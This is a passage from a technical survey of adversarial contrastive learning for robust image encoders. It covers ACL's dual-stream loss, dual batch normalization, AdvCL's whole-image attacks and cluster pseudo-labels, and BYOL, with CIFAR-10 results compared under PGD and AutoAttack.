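Jiang and colleagues used five attack steps of 2/255, half as many as Chen and colleagues used in their puzzle pretraining. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder for 1,000 epochs in batches of 512 images, with SimCLR's augmentation and projection head.

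### The dual-stream algorithm

For each batch, the dual stream runs four steps:

1. Draw two random views of every image.
2. Attack both views of each pair together, to get the perturbations $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$.
3. Compute the NT-Xent loss on the clean pairs and again on the attacked pairs, and add the two.
4. Update the network to lower the sum.

The loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DS}} = \ell_{\mathrm{NT}}\big(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j;\, \theta, \theta_{\mathrm{clean}}\big) + w\, \ell_{\mathrm{NT}}\big(\tilde{x}_i + \delta_i, \tilde{x}_j + \delta_j;\, \theta, \theta_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)$$

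Here $\theta$ denotes the weights that both streams share, while $\theta_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}$ are separate sets of normalization parameters. The weight $w$ is 1 by default. ICLR Blogposts gives a later, more general form that multiplies the attacked term by $1 + \omega$ and the clean term by $1 - \omega$, with $\omega$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\omega$ to 0 recovers the original loss. A later method, DynACL, builds on the dual stream.

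ACL gives the attacked views much more weight than RoCL does. In the earlier example, the loss was 0.18 for the clean views and 1.17 after the attack, and ACL counts both terms in full. The pull on a positive is proportional to one minus the fraction inside the logarithm. This is 0.17 for the clean pair and 0.69 for the attacked pair, so training pulls the attacked pair together about four times as hard. RoCL's main term pulled harder on the clean positive, because its clean and attacked positives shared one logarithm.

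Each stream also has its own positives and negatives. No term compares a clean view with its attacked version, and only the shared weights connect the two streams. The loss therefore allows the network to represent a clean truck and an attacked truck quite differently, as long as it is consistent within each stream.

### What each design adds

To compare the designs, Jiang and colleagues put each encoder through adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) on CIFAR-10, using the TRADES loss with weight 6:

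| Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| A2A | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| A2S | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| DS | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Pretraining with SimCLR improves clean accuracy but does little for robustness. Attacking both views (A2A) raises PGD accuracy by only 0.15 points over SimCLR and lowers clean accuracy by almost three points, to below that of a network with no pretraining.

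Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how aggressively A2A enforces agreement between views. It trains the encoder only on worst-case views, which they argue degrades the features. The encoder may discard any detail an attack could exploit, including details that help classify ordinary pictures, and A2A has no clean loss to counteract this.

The dual stream's result fits this account. It contains the same attacked pair as A2A, yet scores 3.5 points higher than A2A in clean accuracy and 2.7 points higher in PGD accuracy, so attacking both views isn't harmful in itself. However, the dual stream also trains on twice as many views per batch, which may explain part of the gain. Its lead over A2S is smaller, at 0.71 points of PGD accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues give one figure per design with no spread across runs.

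"Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning" also likens the dual-stream loss to Mądry's adversarial training, which it describes as balancing standard and worst-case terms. But Mądry's objective has no clean term, so TRADES, which does have one, is a closer comparison.

After adversarial fine-tuning, the dual stream also beat SimCLR on clean accuracy, by 0.62 points, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that it might be the better pretraining even for people who don't care about attacks. But with a linear classifier trained on clean images, its best clean accuracy was 91.02%, about the same as the 91.25% that Kim and colleagues measured for SimCLR.

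### Dual batch normalization

A batch normalization layer standardizes each channel of the network's internal signals and then rescales it:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. At test time, the layer uses their running averages from training. The scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ are learned parameters.

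*Dual batch normalization* keeps two sets of all four numbers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares every other weight. The second set is small, since a ResNet-18 has about 9,600 scales and offsets among some 11 million parameters.

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) proposed the extra set for supervised training. They argued that clean and attacked images follow different distributions, so statistics from a mixed batch describe neither. As an invented example, suppose a channel has mean 0 on clean images and mean 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A half-and-half batch has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. After standardization, the clean values center on −0.71 and the attacked values on +0.71, so the later layers must process two shifted versions of every signal.

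Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, gave evidence that normalizing clean and attacked images together hurts robustness. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with labels and tested it with a 2,000-step attack at 16/255 toward a random wrong class. Accuracy under attack was 20.9% when clean and attacked images shared one set of normalization layers, 38.3% when each had its own set, and 39.2% when the model trained only on attacked images.

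A2S and DS both mix clean and attacked images, so Jiang and colleagues gave each of them two sets of batch normalization parameters, one for each kind of image. With one shared set, DS reached 73.15% clean and 40.10% PGD accuracy after AFF, and A2S reached 75.15% and 35.60%. A network that starts from random weights reaches 79.90% and 49.36%, so pretraining with a shared set was far worse than no pretraining, even after adversarial fine-tuning on all the labels.

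Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation, though not on the remedy. Duplicating the layer separates the scales and offsets as well as the statistics. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) tested the two changes separately, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels. With everything shared, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training. When only the statistics were shared, it matched full dual batch normalization. Layers that compute their statistics on each image alone, which rules out mixing, also lost robustness unless the scales and offsets were separate.

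Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, again with labels, and added AutoAttack. At a budget of 8/255 they found:

| Normalization | Clean (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 |
| Two full sets | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 |
| Shared statistics, separate scale and offset | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 |
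| Separate statistics, shared scale and offset | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 |

Where there are two sets, the figures are for the set used on attacked images. Separating only the statistics, or only the scales and offsets, recovers most of the benefit at this budget. At 16/255, separate scales and offsets alone matched two full sets, at about 23% accuracy under AutoAttack, while separate statistics alone gave 10.64%.

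Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network is learning two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, and needs a few separate parameters for each. When they computed clean and attacked statistics with the same scales and offsets, the large gap that Xie and Yuille had seen between the two nearly vanished. Jiang and colleagues always duplicated the whole batch normalization layer, so their ablation doesn't show whether contrastive pretraining benefits from the separate statistics or from the separate scales and offsets. The evidence from supervised training favors the scales and offsets.

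The first row of the table also shows that PGD can overstate robustness. The network with one shared set looks nearly as robust as the others under PGD, but its accuracy collapses under AutoAttack. All of ACL's ablations use PGD accuracy, which would miss a failure of this kind.

### Two encoders in one set of weights

After dual-stream pretraining, a user has to choose which normalization set to run the encoder with. Jiang and colleagues froze the shared weights, tried both sets, and trained a linear classifier on clean images (SLF) or attacked ones (ALF):

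| Normalization set | Linear classifier | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | SLF | 91.02 | 0.20 |
| Clean | ALF | 82.63 | 0.28 |
| Attacked | SLF | 79.76 | 30.31 |
| Attacked | ALF | 74.22 | 44.22 |

With the clean set, the encoder behaves like an ordinary SimCLR encoder, accurate but not robust to attacks. Its features are not stable enough even for a classifier trained on attacked images. With the attacked set, the same convolutional weights give a robust encoder that is 11 points less accurate on clean images under SLF. Robustness therefore depends on combining the shared weights with the attacked set, which makes up less than 0.1% of the parameters.

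Jiang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two sets capture distinct statistics. Tests by Zhang and colleagues point to the scales and offsets instead. When they kept the attacked set's scales and offsets in their supervised network but recomputed the statistics from clean images, PGD accuracy went from 51.33% to 51.75%. With the clean set's scales and offsets, PGD accuracy stayed at or near zero whichever images the statistics came from.

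The choice of set matters much less if the user then fine-tunes the whole network. Starting AFF from the clean set gave DS 82.46% clean and 52.36% PGD accuracy, both within half a point of the results from the attacked set. An encoder with 0.20% PGD accuracy under SLF can thus be almost as good a starting point as one with 30.31%. It was also a better starting point than SimCLR, which also had almost no PGD accuracy under SLF but reached only 49.97% after AFF. The shared weights therefore carry something useful from the attacked stream, but the benefit appears only after full fine-tuning.

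*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that there is no way to know whether a test image is clean or attacked. A deployed classifier therefore cannot pick the right set for each image, so Jiang and colleagues use the attacked set for all images by default and accept lower accuracy on clean ones.

On these linear tests, ACL looks weaker than RoCL, which had a reported PGD accuracy of 40.27% under SLF and 47.69% under ALF. But the two papers used different training and test code, and other groups that reran ACL got different scores.

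### Training with 1% of the labels

ACL's most striking result concerns the case where a few labels exist. Jiang and colleagues kept the labels of 10% or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which at 1% means about 50 pictures per class, and used the remaining images without labels. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pretrain an encoder with the dual stream on all the images.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it on the few labeled images, without attacks, and use this classifier to assign class probabilities to every image. These serve as pseudo-labels.
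3. Go back to the pretrained weights and train them adversarially on all the images, with the true labels and the pseudo-labels.

The loss in the third step, up to division by the batch size, is

$$a\, \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(\hat{x}_l, y_l) + (1 - a)\, T^2 \ell_{\mathrm{dist}}(\hat{x}_l, p_l) + T^2 \ell_{\mathrm{dist}}(\hat{x}_u, p_u) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{p}(x), \hat{p}(\hat{x})\big)$$

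Hats on images mark attacked versions, and the subscripts $l$ and $u$ stand for labeled and unlabeled. The first term is the usual classification loss with true labels $y_l$. The two distillation terms $\ell_{\mathrm{dist}}$ train the network to match the probabilities $p_l$ and $p_u$ from the second step, which the temperature $T$ makes less extreme. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight on labeled images between true labels and pseudo-labels. The last term comes from TRADES, and $\hat{p}$ stands for the network's predicted probabilities.

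The commands Jiang and colleagues published start the second and third steps from different normalization sets. The robust model starts from the attacked set, and the pseudo-labeling model starts from the clean set. This makes sense because the pseudo-labeling model only has to be accurate on clean images, where the clean set is far better.

Apart from the pretraining, the recipe comes from UAT++, a method that Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* On CIFAR-10, they found that 32,000 extra images without labels brought over 97% of the improvement that the same images brought with labels. Jiang and colleagues compared UAT++ without pretraining, with the missing-patch puzzle, and with ACL. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then PGD accuracy, in percent:

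| Labels kept | No pretraining | Missing-patch puzzle | ACL (DS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.79 / 50.43 | 72.16 / 50.37 | 76.66 / 51.09 |
| 1% | 41.88 / 30.46 | 53.54 / 37.75 | 75.66 / 50.67 |

With 10% of the labels, pretraining hardly affects robustness, and ACL's advantage is mostly in clean accuracy. When the labels are cut to 1%, the other two methods lose between 12 and 29 points on each measure, while ACL loses at most one. ACL's robust accuracy is then 50.67%, slightly higher than the 49.36% of a network trained from random weights with all the labels, although ACL's clean accuracy is about four points lower.

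The reason seems to be the quality of the pseudo-labels. With 1% of the labels, the second-step classifier was right on 86.73% of the training images when it started from ACL's weights, 46.75% when it started from the puzzle's, and 37.67% without pretraining. The final clean accuracies follow the same order. A network trained on mostly wrong labels is unlikely to become accurate, however well it resists attacks.

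This explanation makes it less clear how much adversarial pretraining contributed. Good pseudo-labels require accuracy on clean images, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to the label efficiency of contrastive learning. Plain SimCLR might produce equally good pseudo-labels, but they did not include it in this comparison. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper called the 1% result "amazing," wondered whether it was reliable, and asked for comparisons with more methods.

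### How fast fine-tuning works, and how far the gains extend

When Jiang and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the dual-stream encoder with all the labels, its robust accuracy on held-out images reached 47.38% after one epoch. A network that started from random weights took 75 epochs to reach the same accuracy. Part of that gap may come from the training schedule, since robust accuracy usually jumps when the learning rate drops. The comparison also lacks a run from SimCLR's weights, which matters because ordinary pretraining shortened fine-tuning about as much as robust pretraining did in the puzzle experiments. The speedup applies only to fine-tuning, which followed 1,000 epochs of pretraining.

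Longer fine-tuning can reduce robustness. When Jiang and colleagues kept the learning rate high for longer, robust accuracy began to fall before the rate dropped and ended one point lower. This is robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on the attacked training images while it gets worse on new ones.

The gains after AFF were larger on CIFAR-100 and smaller for a bigger network. On CIFAR-100, dual-stream pretraining raised PGD accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33% and clean accuracy from 49.12% to 56.77%. With a wide 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy rose from 55.46% to 56.72%, a gain about a third as large as with a ResNet-18.

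Jiang and colleagues also tested 19 "unforeseen attacks" on CIFAR-10, which are common corruptions such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. ACL beat the missing-patch puzzle by 2.42 points on average and did worse only on Gaussian noise, by 0.23 points. No adversary chooses these corruptions, so they test a different kind of robustness from PGD.

Reproducing the figures requires care with the settings. The paper gives 25 epochs of fine-tuning as the default, but the published command for CIFAR-10 runs 100. Jiang and colleagues also warn that results get worse with versions of PyTorch other than 1.5.0 and 1.5.1.

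## Attacking the uncropped image and adding cluster labels: AdvCL

RoCL and ACL gave their best protection only when users followed pretraining with adversarial training of either the linear classifier or the whole network. Fan and colleagues wanted an encoder that stays robust under an ordinary linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF). That would save users time, since an epoch of adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) took about 24 times as long as an epoch of SLF in their tests. Their method, AdvCL, attacks the whole image instead of a crop and adds pseudo-labels to the pretraining.

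### How robustness gets lost

Fan and colleagues blame a mismatch between two tasks. Contrastive pretraining teaches the encoder to tell each image from every other, but a classifier has to put thousands of different trucks into one class. Suppose an attack moves the representation of a truck a third of the way toward that of a car. The attacked truck is still more similar to its own clean views than to the car, so the contrastive loss stays fairly low. But if a linear classifier's boundary between trucks and cars lies within that first third, the classifier will label the truck a car.

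The size of the loss shows in how much PGD accuracy rises when the linear classifier trains on attacked images (ALF) instead of clean ones. Fan and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

| Pretraining | SLF, PGD (%) | ALF, PGD (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 44.40 | 46.75 | 2.35 |
| RoCL | 39.54 | 43.11 | 3.57 |
| ACL | 42.87 | 45.40 | 2.53 |
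| AdvCL | 50.45 | 52.01 | 1.56 |

AdvCL has the smallest difference, and its SLF result is higher than the ALF results of the other three. The mismatch can't fully explain the difference, because the supervised encoder learned from the same ten classes that the final classifier uses and still gains almost as much from ALF as ACL does. SLF itself probably causes some of the loss, whatever the pretraining.

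### Four views of each image

For each image $x$, AdvCL uses two random crops $t_1(x)$ and $t_2(x)$, also flipped and recolored, an attacked copy $x + \delta$ of the whole picture, and a filtered copy $x_h$ that keeps only fine detail. The contrastive loss for $m$ views $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of one image is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}(v_1, \dots, v_m) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j \neq i} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

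Each view is used in turn as the anchor $i$, and each other view of the same image as its positive $j$. The set $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains all the other views in the batch, including the positives. With four views of each of 512 images, it contains 2,047 views, three of which are positives. With two views per image, the formula reduces to SimCLR's loss, apart from averaging.

RoCL put all its positives inside one logarithm, which weakened the pull on the distant attacked view. AdvCL gives each positive pair its own logarithm. With about 2,000 negatives in the denominator, its loss pulls near and distant positives roughly equally.

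The attack takes five PGD steps within the usual budget of 8/255 to raise this loss. It changes the uncropped image, as an attacker at test time would. AdvCL's crops can cover as little as 20% of an image, which on CIFAR is a patch about 14 pixels wide, stretched to 32. An attack on the stretched patch can add detail finer than the original image's pixels, which no attacker could put into a real test image. Researchers have since commonly described adversarial contrastive learning in terms of an attack on the whole image. Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024) use this attack in their general formula in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*.

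The filtered view comes from a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves carry broad areas of light and color, while fast waves carry edges and texture. If $q = \mathcal{F}(x)$ is the transform, the filter is

$$q_h(i,j) = \mathbb{1}_{[d((i,j),\,c)\, \geq\, r]}\; q(i,j), \qquad x_h = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(q_h)$$

Here $c$ is the center of the spectrum, which holds the lowest frequencies, $d$ is the Euclidean distance to it, and the radius $r$ is 8. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 entries in each color's spectrum, and the filter sets the roughly 200 nearest the center to zero and keeps the rest. Most of a photograph's contrast is usually in the deleted fifth, so the filtered image looks like a faint drawing of outlines and texture.

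Fan and colleagues justify this view by citing earlier research that linked high frequencies to good performance on new images and found that attacks concentrate there. The second finding could equally support the opposite design, since an encoder that relied less on fine detail might be harder to attack.

### Pseudo-labels from clusters

To prepare the encoder for classification without using labels, AdvCL uses the existing technique ClusterFit. Before training starts, a separate pretrained encoder turns every training image into a representation. The k-means algorithm then sorts these representations into $K$ clusters by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest of $K$ centers and moving each center to the average of its cluster. Each image's cluster number becomes its pseudo-label.

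AdvCL trains on these pseudo-labels adversarially, as if they were real ones. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta, \theta_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(t_1(x), t_2(x), x + \delta, x_h; \theta\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)} \max_{\|\delta_{\mathrm{ce}}\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\phi_{\theta_c}(f_\theta(x + \delta_{\mathrm{ce}})), c\big)$$

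In the second term, $c$ is the pseudo-label, $\phi_{\theta_c}$ is a linear classifier with weights $\theta_c$, and $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. The classifier is attached directly to the encoder $f_\theta$, without the projection head, just as a user's classifier will be after pretraining. The term therefore trains the encoder to keep the clusters linearly separable under attack.

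Nobody knows the right number of groups in advance, so Fan and colleagues cluster the images five times, with $K$ set to 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500. Each clustering has its own linear classifier, and the second term averages the five losses. On CIFAR-10, the average group has 25,000 images when $K = 2$ and 100 when $K = 500$.

Each training step thus needs two attacks, $\delta$ against the contrastive loss and $\delta_{\mathrm{ce}}$ against the pseudo-labels. With these attacks and the extra views, AdvCL takes about three times as long to train as ACL. Fan and colleagues extend dual batch normalization to three sets of layers, one for each kind of attack and one for unattacked views. They don't test this choice in their ablations. Three years later, Zhang, Tang and Cao still found no clear conclusion in the literature on whether separate normalization layers are necessary.

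### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

Fan and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs and compared it with earlier methods on CIFAR-10:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | AutoAttack (%) | PGD (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | SLF | 42.22 | 44.40 | 79.77 |
| ACL | SLF | 39.13 | 42.87 | 77.88 |
| AdvCL | SLF | 42.57 | 50.45 | 80.85 |
| Supervised adversarial training | AFF | 46.19 | 49.89 | 79.86 |
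| ACL | AFF | 49.27 | 52.82 | 82.19 |
| AdvCL | AFF | 49.77 | 52.77 | 83.62 |

With a plain linear classifier, AdvCL leads ACL by 7.6 points under PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack. Its lead over supervised adversarial training falls from six points under PGD to about a third of a point under AutoAttack. After AFF, AdvCL and ACL differ in robustness by at most half a point, but AdvCL's clean accuracy is still 1.4 points higher.

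AdvCL's PGD accuracy under SLF is 7.9 points higher than its AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 3.7 points for ACL and 2.2 for supervised training. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) treat such a wide gap as a sign of gradient masking, which hinders weak attacks without making the model robust, and they advise against using PGD accuracy at all to compare defenses. Fan and colleagues checked for masking by varying the number of PGD steps and the attack budget, and AdvCL stayed ahead of the other methods throughout. But these were all PGD attacks, which can share the same weaknesses.

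The transfer results follow the same pattern. When Fan and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 and trained the linear classifier on STL-10, AdvCL beat ACL by 4.0 points under PGD (35.80% against 31.80%) but by only 0.45 points under AutoAttack (25.74% against 25.29%). From CIFAR-100 to STL-10, AdvCL was 0.9 points behind ACL under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was higher in both cases, by 7.9 and 4.8 points.

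AdvCL does well on its original goal even under the stricter test. Luo and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies for it of 42.57% with SLF and 42.54% with ALF, so training the linear classifier on attacked images does not make AdvCL more robust. In the same comparison, ALF raises ACL's accuracy from 37.62% to 40.91%. That is within two points of AdvCL, and ACL's encoder takes much less compute to train.

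### What each part contributes

To find out which views matter, Fan and colleagues changed the set of views and tested each encoder with SLF on CIFAR-10:

| Views in the contrastive loss | PGD (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attacked crop, one clean crop | 42.12 | 77.07 |
| Two attacked crops | 42.48 | 73.12 |
| Two attacked crops, two clean crops | 43.51 | 74.22 |
| Attacked whole image, two clean crops | 50.19 | 80.17 |
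| The same, plus low frequencies | 49.51 | 79.83 |
| The same, plus low and high frequencies | 50.03 | 80.14 |
| The same, plus high frequencies | 50.45 | 80.85 |

The last row matches the full method's result, so all the rows apparently include the pseudo-labels.

Moving the attack from the crops to the whole image makes by far the largest difference, raising PGD accuracy by 6.7 points and clean accuracy by six. Extra views can't explain this, because the better encoder trains on three views per image and the worse one on four. Different training settings are also an unlikely cause. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DeACL, point out that AdvCL uses a weight decay (which shrinks the weights toward zero during training) 100 times as strong as that of RoCL and ACL. But the row with two attacked and two clean crops, the closest to ACL's design, has almost the same PGD accuracy as ACL (43.51%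 and 42.87%).

However, this change both moves the attack and adds an uncropped picture with its original colors to the contrastive loss. Fan and colleagues did not test attacked crops with a clean whole image, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from moving the attack and how much from training on pictures that look like the test images. Zhang and colleagues describe the same design as strong augmentation for clean views and weak augmentation for attacked ones. On that account, milder augmentation could bring a similar benefit without a separate whole-image view.

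The 6.7-point gain was also measured only against PGD. Under AutoAttack it would be only two or three points if the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is like ACL's for the encoders trained on attacked crops and like AdvCL's for the others. The gain in clean accuracy doesn't depend on which attack is used for evaluation.

The high-frequency view adds only 0.26 points of PGD accuracy and 0.68 points of clean accuracy, and the low-frequency view slightly lowers both. Fan and colleagues report one result per setting, with no spread across runs, so differences this small may be noise.

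Pseudo-labels help more, mainly on clean images. Without them, PGD accuracy is 48.89% and clean accuracy 77.73%, so the full method gains 1.6 and 3.1 points. Fan and colleagues also varied the number of clusters and the encoder that supplies the representations:

| Encoder used for clustering | Clusters | PGD (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no pseudo-labels) | – | 48.89 | 77.73 |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50.10 | 80.34 |
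| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 49.21 | 79.52 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 10 | 50.16 | 78.27 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 100 | 49.27 | 78.08 |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 2 | 50.09 | 79.72 |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 10 | 50.12 | 79.93 |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 100 | 49.16 | 79.07 |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 500 | 49.03 | 78.96 |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | All five counts | 50.45 | 80.85 |

Ten clusters is the best single choice, perhaps because CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Combining the five cluster counts does slightly better and doesn't require knowing the number of classes. Two clusters work almost as well as ten, which is more surprising because splitting the images into two groups gives very little information about ten classes. Part of the benefit may therefore come from adversarial training through a linear classifier, almost regardless of what the labels are.

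Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) independently got similar results in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*. They trained CoreACL, a stripped-down version of AdvCL that uses only two clean crops and the attacked whole image. It reached 50.27% PGD accuracy and 78.90% clean accuracy, against 51.00% and 81.35% for their own run of AdvCL. Together, the high-frequency view and the pseudo-labels added 0.7 points of PGD accuracy and 2.5 points of clean accuracy.

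### The dispute over ImageNet

By default, AdvCL gets its clusters from an encoder trained with SimCLR on ImageNet, a large set of images that RoCL and ACL don't use. Luo and colleagues consider the comparison with those methods unfair because of the extra data, and they reran AdvCL with a clustering encoder trained only on the dataset used in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues object that the comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the ImageNet encoder.

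The ablation by Fan and colleagues suggests that this should hardly matter. With ten clusters, the CIFAR-10 encoder gave 50.10% PGD and 80.34% clean accuracy, and the ImageNet encoder gave 50.12% and 79.93%. They write that ImageNet representations work best because they generalize better, but their figures show no advantage for ImageNet at equal cluster counts. Their best result also combines five cluster counts, which they did not try with the CIFAR-10 encoder.

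Luo and colleagues found a large one:

| Clustering encoder | Fine-tuning | AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SLF | 42.57 | 80.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLF | 37.46 | 73.23 |
| ImageNet | ALF | 42.54 | 79.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALF | 37.28 | 73.15 |
| ImageNet | AFF | 49.97 | 83.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | AFF | 48.58 | 82.31 |

Under SLF, the version without ImageNet is no more robust than ACL in their tests (37.62%) and six points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, removing ImageNet lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 4.3 points and clean accuracy by almost 11 points.

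Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of attack, since Fan and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 version only with PGD. If the gap between its PGD and AutoAttack accuracy were the same as the default version's, its AutoAttack accuracy would be about 42%, still well above 37.46%. The choice of test attack doesn't affect clean accuracy, yet the two groups' clean results differ by seven points for what should be nearly the same method.

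The two groups also tested their encoders differently. Fan and colleagues report the best model in each setting, whereas Luo and colleagues report the last result of fine-tuning and start the linear classifier on CIFAR-10 at a tenth of the learning rate. The ImageNet figures under SLF are identical to those Fan and colleagues published, so that pair of rows probably mixes the two procedures. But Fan and colleagues published no AutoAttack figure for ALF, so Luo and colleagues presumably measured it themselves. Their clean accuracy for the same encoder, 79.41%, is almost equal to the 79.39% Fan and colleagues obtained. The gap between the two clustering encoders is just as wide under ALF, so the test procedure is unlikely to be the main cause.

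Poor clusters are another possible explanation for the 73% clean accuracy, but an unlikely one. Luo and colleagues' replacement encoder had a clean accuracy of 88.15% on CIFAR-10, about three points below the SimCLR encoder that Kim and colleagues trained with the same architecture. But without any pseudo-labels, Fan and colleagues still reached 77.73% clean accuracy and Yu and colleagues 78.90%. To lower that to 73%, the new pseudo-labels would have to be worse than none, even though their weight was only 0.2. The number of clusters is also unlikely to be the cause, since it changed clean accuracy by no more than a point in the ablation.

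Training length may also explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues saw "severe overfitting" when they trained AdvCL for 1,000 epochs and got better results by stopping at 400. However, the fine-tuning command published in *AdvCL* (2021), the code page of Fan, Liu and colleagues, loads the encoder from epoch 1,000, so overfitting should have affected the original results too. It would explain the difference only if it is worse with clusters from CIFAR-10, which neither group tested.

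AdvCL did well in the rerun on STL-10, where there were no ImageNet pseudo-labels to use. Luo and colleagues measured 45.26% AutoAttack accuracy for AdvCL and 33.24% for ACL. AdvCL can therefore be much more robust than ACL without ImageNet, at least on a dataset with 100,000 unlabeled pictures. For CIFAR-10, the results of Fan and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues make it likely that AdvCL's PGD and clean accuracy depend little on ImageNet. Its AutoAttack accuracy without ImageNet is less certain, because the only figure is the low one from the rerun, and most of the seven-point difference in clean accuracy remains unexplained.

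## Training without negative examples: BYORL and momentum encoders

RoCL, ACL and AdvCL take their negatives from the current batch, so the batch has to be fairly large, and every image in it needs its own multi-step attack. Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents (BYORL) uses no negatives. Adversarial momentum-contrastive pretraining (AMOC) stores old negatives so that the batch can be smaller. Both use a *momentum encoder*, a second copy of the network whose weights slowly follow those of the first.

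### BYOL and the risk of a constant output

BYORL adds attacks to BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020). BYOL trains an *online network*, made up of an encoder, a projection head and one more small network, the *predictor*. Beside it runs a *target network*, which has its own encoder and projection head but no predictor. Given two views $v$ and $v'$ of an image, the online network processes $v$ and tries to predict the target network's output for $v'$. If $\kappa_\theta(v)$ is the prediction and $\gamma_\xi(v')$ is the target's output, the loss is

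$$\mathcal{L} = 2 - 2\cos\big(\kappa_\theta(v),\, \gamma_\xi(v')\big)$$

A cosine of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.2, and a perfect match gives 0. The formula uses no other images. BYOL then swaps the two views, computes the loss again, and adds the two losses.

Gradient descent changes only the online weights $\theta$ and treats the target's output as fixed, a rule known as *stop-gradient*. After each step, the target weights $\xi$ move slightly toward the online ones:

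$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1 - m)\,\theta$$

The momentum $m$ rises from 0.996 to 1 over the course of training. At 0.996, each step moves the target weights 0.4% of the way toward the online weights. Users keep only the online encoder after training.

If both networks output the same vector for every image, the loss is zero but the encoder is useless. SimCLR's negatives prevent this *collapse*, but BYOL's loss has no term against it. Grill and colleagues never observed collapse and offer a hypothesis about why. If the predictor is always optimal, the loss measures how uncertain the target's output remains once the online output is known. When the target separates trucks from frogs, an online network that also separates them leaves little uncertainty, while a constant output leaves a lot. Gradient descent on the online parameters $\theta$ therefore can't reduce the loss by discarding information.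 Gradient descent on the target parameters $\xi$ could, because a constant target is the easiest to predict, but $\xi$ is only updated by slowly copying $\theta$, which gives the predictor time to adapt.

Their ablation on ImageNet, with a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, fits this account:

| Negatives | Predictor | Target network | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 72.5 (BYOL) |
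| No | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| Yes | No | No | 69.4 (SimCLR) |
| Yes | No | Yes | 70.7 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 70.9 |

Without negatives, the network collapses to an accuracy close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing if either the predictor or the target network, a slow copy of the main network, is missing. However, the target network can be removed if the predictor learns faster than the rest of the network, a setup that reached 66.5%. SimSiam, a later simplification, has no target network and relies on the predictor and the stop-gradient.

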